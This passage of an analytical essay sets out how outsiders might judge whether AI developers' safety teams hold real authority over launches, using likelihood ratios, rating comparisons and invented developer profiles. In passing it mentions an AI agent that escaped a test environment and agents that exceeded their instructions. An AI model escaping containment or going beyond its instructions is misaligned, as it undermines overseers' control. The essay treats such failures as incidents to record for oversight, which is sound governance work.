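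Assigning assessors to developers at random would be difficult while only a few organisations can assess advanced models, but a fund could pay these organisations, and two of them could take turns at each developer. If one regularly found overrides where the other found none, outsiders would have reason to doubt the more lenient one. An assessor can also publish the length and terms of its access before starting, so that the public would notice if a developer ended an unwelcome inspection early.

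## Combining the indicators into a judgement

Even a good inspection leaves an outsider with different kinds of evidence, such as a clause in a safety framework, two delayed launches, a shrinking budget and a few candid interviews. Ellul and Yerramilli could check their combined score for banks against the banks' losses. Outsiders can't do that for AI developers, so they need another way to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

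### Why the bank method does not carry over

Ellul and Yerramilli had 72 banks, up to 16 years of data on each, and a measure of tail risk that financial firms themselves widely use. A study of leading AI developers might have five companies. Suppose a researcher ranks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI by the authority of their safety functions, then by safety, and the two rankings match exactly. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, so the two-sided probability of a perfect match or a perfect reversal by chance is 2 ÷ 120, or 1.7%, which passes the usual 5% test. But if two neighbouring companies swap places in one ranking, the result fails the test. Four orders are one such swap away from a perfect match. Counting those four, the perfect match and the reversals of all five gives a two-sided probability of 10 ÷ 120, or 8.3%.

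Real ratings differ by just such a swap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind above Meta but put the other three companies in the same order. The choice of rating could therefore decide whether a researcher's result counted as significant. Both ratings also mostly describe how companies manage risk, and there is no agreed way to rank developers by the harm they cause. Researchers can add up the money banks lose, but for AI they would have to decide how a cyberattack compares with a harmed teenager, or with an agent that escaped a test environment but hurt nobody.

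Testing more indicators makes a false result more likely. If a researcher tests six unrelated indicators against the same safety ranking of five developers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will match or reverse the ranking perfectly. Counting launches instead of companies helps less than it seems to. Sixty launches by five developers still involve only five safety functions, because all of a company's launches go through much the same executives and rules.

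Those rules also change quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced the following February. A researcher comparing a developer with itself over time, as the bank study did with banks, might find only a few launches under each version.

The weights also cannot be derived from the data here, although the RMI's were, using a principal component. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises against such methods when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. With six indicators and five developers, one company's unusual pay structure could change all the weights.

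### How much a launch record is worth

An outsider can assess a single developer by asking whether the evidence is more probable if the safety function has real authority or if its authority is nominal, meaning that launches would be the same without it. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours real authority.

Suppose a visible hold occurs in 10% of launches if the safety function has real authority, and in 1% if its authority is nominal, because executives sometimes delay a launch for their own reasons. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The probability of no holds in 12 launches is then 0.9¹², or 28%, under real authority and 0.99¹², or 89%, under nominal authority, so a record with no holds favours nominal authority by about 3 to 1. The probability of exactly one hold is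 38% under real authority (12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹) and 11% under nominal authority, so one hold favours real authority by about 3.5 to 1. If a reader initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, the probability of real authority would be 24% after no holds and 78% after one.

These results depend heavily on the assumed rates:

| Situation | Visible holds per launch, real and nominal | No holds in 12 launches | One hold in 12 launches |
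|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% and 1% | 3.1 to 1 for nominal | 3.5 to 1 for real |
| Product teams anticipate objections | 2% and 1% | 1.1 to 1 for nominal | 1.8 to 1 for real |
| Nominal developer relabels ordinary delays | 10% and 5% | 1.9 to 1 for nominal | 1.1 to 1 for real |
| It relabels delays, and the other developer hides half its holds | 5% and 5% | No evidence | No evidence |

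The second row allows for deterrence, which makes visible holds rare under real authority too. An empty record is then almost worthless as evidence.

Selective disclosure similarly weakens an announced hold as evidence of real authority. A developer with a nominal safety function can describe a few ordinary delays as safety decisions. Once its publicly visible holds reach 5% of launches, a single announcement is barely evidence of real authority. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous because a product manager might also have cancelled the model. If developers whose safety functions have real authority keep half their holds secret, the public record can become useless.

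Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute disagreed over a similar gap in the evidence when grading the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of reported problems deserves credit only if outsiders would probably have heard about any that occurred, which is unlikely at companies that publish very little.

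### How such scores have performed elsewhere

Investors have long bought ratings of how well companies are governed, and one firm selling them maintained that its ratings could have helped investment managers avoid the losses at Enron. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested the ratings that four such firms gave US companies at the end of 2005. If all four measured good governance, their ratings should have agreed, but the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.08 for five of the six pairs and 0.48 for the sixth.

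The ratings also predicted little. The researchers checked which companies later had to restate their accounts, and 108 of 1,489 did. A calculation based on ordinary financial data flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. When the researchers added the rating that best predicted restatements, the calculation flagged 240 companies, of which 28 restated. About one warning in nine was correct either way, so adding the rating caught more restatements mainly because more companies were flagged. The best-known of the four ratings predicted almost nothing. The published version of *Rating the Ratings* (2010) also concludes that such ratings do not give shareholders useful information, and Gwynne, in *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, quotes Gow's advice that companies question whether improving their ratings is worthwhile.

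Surveys of staff have done somewhat better. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used answers from 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear power sites. Two of the researchers worked for the nuclear regulator and one for an industry body. Sites whose staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (a correlation of −0.37) and in the next (−0.27). The overall survey score correlated significantly with six of 11 performance measures in the first year and seven in the second, but only three measures were the same in both years. It did not correlate significantly with workplace accidents in either year.

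Nuclear accidents are so rare that the study used smaller, more frequent failures instead. AI developers could do the same by recording safeguards that failed and agents that exceeded their instructions, including during internal use. Even then, five companies would be too few to reliably detect correlations like those in the nuclear study, where most of the significant ones were between about 0.25 and 0.45 in size. A researcher needs about 85 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and with only five, the correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant. Morrow and colleagues mention an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations were in the expected direction but could have been due to chance.

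A developer that borrows a questionnaire from another industry should also test it first. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (2026), a review of such questionnaires, found that most studies had checked whether a questionnaire's items agreed with one another, but far fewer had checked whether the items measured the same thing in different groups of workers. AI researchers with valuable shares may answer a question about management's commitment to safety differently from reactor operators.

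### Profiles of two invented developers

Despite these problems, a profile can help an outsider organise the evidence, provided nobody mistakes its points for measurements. Here are profiles of two invented developers, Alder and Birch, with 0 to 4 points in each area:

| Area | Alder | Points | Birch | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Head of safety must approve launches; management can waive this in an emergency | 4 | Chief executive decides; head of safety reports to the board | 2 |
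| Launch record | Management used the waiver after four of five objections | 1 | One announced hold and one leaked override in 12 launches | 2 |
| Resources | 8% of computing power, 20 days with the final version | 4 | Share of computing power down from 5% to 4% | 2 |
| Verification | Outside inspector read every launch file | 4 | Public documents and one outside tester's dated report | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | | 8 |
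| Weakest area | | 1 | | 2 |

Adding the points puts Alder well ahead. A weakest-link rule, which scores each developer by its worst area, puts Birch ahead. The weakest-link rule gives the better answer in this case, because Alder's managers bypass the veto nearly every time. Alder also gets four points for an inspection whose main finding was that its safety function is weak. Verification shouldn't earn points, because it affects how confident an outsider can be in the rest of the profile.

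Averaging scores and ranking by the weakest score can put real companies in different orders. Stelling and colleagues averaged scores across four equally weighted areas, which put Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI, by 34% to 33%. Anthropic's weakest area scored 21% and OpenAI's scored 28%, so a weakest-link rule would have put OpenAI ahead.

Which rule is better depends on how the parts of the profile relate to each other. Before a safety function can change a dangerous launch, the launch must enter review, the reviewers must find the danger, and management must act on what they find. Suppose the probabilities of these steps are 90%, 80% and 10% at one company and 60% each at another. Both average 60%, but the first company's safety function would change only 7% of dangerous launches (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1), and the second's would change 22%. The average is misleading here because strong testing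 can't make up for managers who ignore the results.

The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest score as the overall score, suits only steps that a company cannot do without. A written veto is not essential, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a well-informed subordinate can have real authority without any right to decide. The rule also makes the overall score more error-prone than the individual scores. If four true scores are equal and each rating independently has a 20% chance of being one point too low, the lowest will be wrong 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). If a rater also enters zero wherever a company has disclosed nothing, the overall score will mainly reflect how secretive the company is.

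Bank supervisors have argued over the same choice. The Federal Reserve rates large bank holding companies on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Under a system it adopted in 2018, a company with a single "Deficient-1" rating was not "well managed" and could not make certain acquisitions without prior approval. The Federal Reserve relaxed this rule from January 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A company with one Deficient-1 rating now counts as well managed if its other two ratings are good enough, but the lowest rating, "Deficient-2", still disqualifies it. In the Federal Reserve's experience, companies with one Deficient-1 rating were generally strong enough to operate safely. The board approved the change by six votes to one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Michael Barr, who dissented, said it would "weaken large bank oversight" (FindKnowDo, *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System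 for Large Financial Institutions*).

A compromise like this seems sensible for judging AI developers. An outsider could tolerate one moderate weakness, such as short testing time, but treat repeated overrides as disqualifying regardless of the other indicators.

### Indicators that move together

Multiplying likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence when the indicators are not independent. Suppose a reporting line to the board and an expert safety committee each favour real authority by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by 9 to 1. But an attentive board may well create both at once. Suppose that, among developers with the reporting line, 90% of those with real authority and 70% of those with nominal authority also have the committee. The committee then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the two together favour real authority by about 4 to 1.

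Such indicators are hard to separate statistically, even with far more data than AI developers provide. Morrow and colleagues divided safety culture into nine parts, most of which rose and fell together. Sites where staff thought that safety took priority over production had slightly fewer complaints to the regulator the next year. When the researchers adjusted for the other eight parts, the relationship reversed. This is more likely because the nine parts overlapped too much to tell apart with only 63 sites than because putting safety first caused complaints.

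An outsider should group indicators by their probable cause before combining them. A senior title, a place on the leadership page and a seat at executive meetings may all result from one promotion, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### Gaming and pointless holds

Publishing an indicator can make it less informative. Suppose the head of safety reports to the board at 60% of developers whose safety function has real authority, and at 20% of those where its authority is nominal. This reporting line then favours real authority by 3 to 1. Once raters reward it, a developer that ignores its safety staff can quickly adopt it by redrawing its organisation chart. If the shares rise to 90% and 80%, the ratio falls to 1.1 to 1.

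Daines and colleagues heard anecdotally that managers changed their companies' practices to improve their governance ratings. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring may likewise encourage developers to make commitments mainly for their reputation. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

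Holds are harder to fake than titles, but a developer could still stage one by announcing a launch date it never intended to keep and then postponing the launch by a week "for safety". At the starting rates in the likelihood example, three staged holds in 12 launches would appear to favour real authority by more than 400 to 1.

Rewarding holds could also do harm. If a new version fixes a dangerous flaw in the model on sale, a pointless delay leaves customers with the flawed one. Safety staff who feel they have to object regularly to look powerful will find it harder to persuade management of a serious concern. Raters should therefore count a hold only if the objection came before the decision, the developer's changes addressed it, and the developer gave something up by delaying.

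A better measure is the share of objections that management accepts, but safety staff can distort this too. If management accepts four of eight objections, and staff then stop raising the four they expect to lose, the share rises from 50% to 100% even though nothing has improved. To detect this, outsiders need a confidential survey of staff about objections they did not raise. Inspectors can also make gaming harder by not revealing in advance which launch files they will read.

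### From evidence to a range

The following procedure uses the evidence without hiding how thin it is.

1. State both hypotheses for one kind of decision. Authority can differ from one risk to another, so "Birch's safety function has real authority" is too broad. "It can delay a flagship model by a month over a serious cybersecurity risk" is specific enough to test.
2. List what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the record. This includes how often holds should occur and how many of them outsiders would hear about. People who disagree about the company should each supply their own rates.
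3. Gather the evidence, group the indicators that probably share a cause, and give each group a range of likelihood ratios.
4. Record what is missing and who chose not to disclose it. The OECD handbook explains that no statistical test can show whether data are missing because of what they would reveal, and it warns that filling gaps with estimates is both "seductive and dangerous". If a rater replaced every undisclosed number of overrides with the industry average, the companies with the most overrides would gain the most from silence.
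5. Give a range of probabilities instead of a grade, and name the evidence that would narrow it most.

For Birch, the third step might produce these invented ratios, where numbers above 1 favour real authority:

| Evidence | Least favourable reading | Most favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to the board | 1 | 2 |
| One announced hold | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| One leaked override | 0.25 | 0.5 |
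| Smaller share of computing power | 0.7 | 1 |
| All four multiplied | 0.19 | 3.5 |

The probability that Birch's safety function has real authority is between 16% and 78% if we start from even odds, and between 6% and 54% if we start from a probability of one in four. A grade of C would hide how wide these ranges are and how much they depend on the starting point.

Suppose an inspector finds that Birch's safety function objected to six launches, and that management accepted four of the objections. If management would accept 70% of objections when the function has real authority and 30% when its authority is nominal, this finding favours real authority by 5.4 to 1. This ratio replaces those for the announced hold and the leaked override, which are among the six cases and would otherwise count twice. Starting from even odds, combining it with the ratios for the reporting line and the computing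 share gives a 79% to 92% probability of real authority. If management had accepted only two of the six objections, the range would be 11% to 27%, so an outsider would learn more from the six case files than from everything Birch has published.
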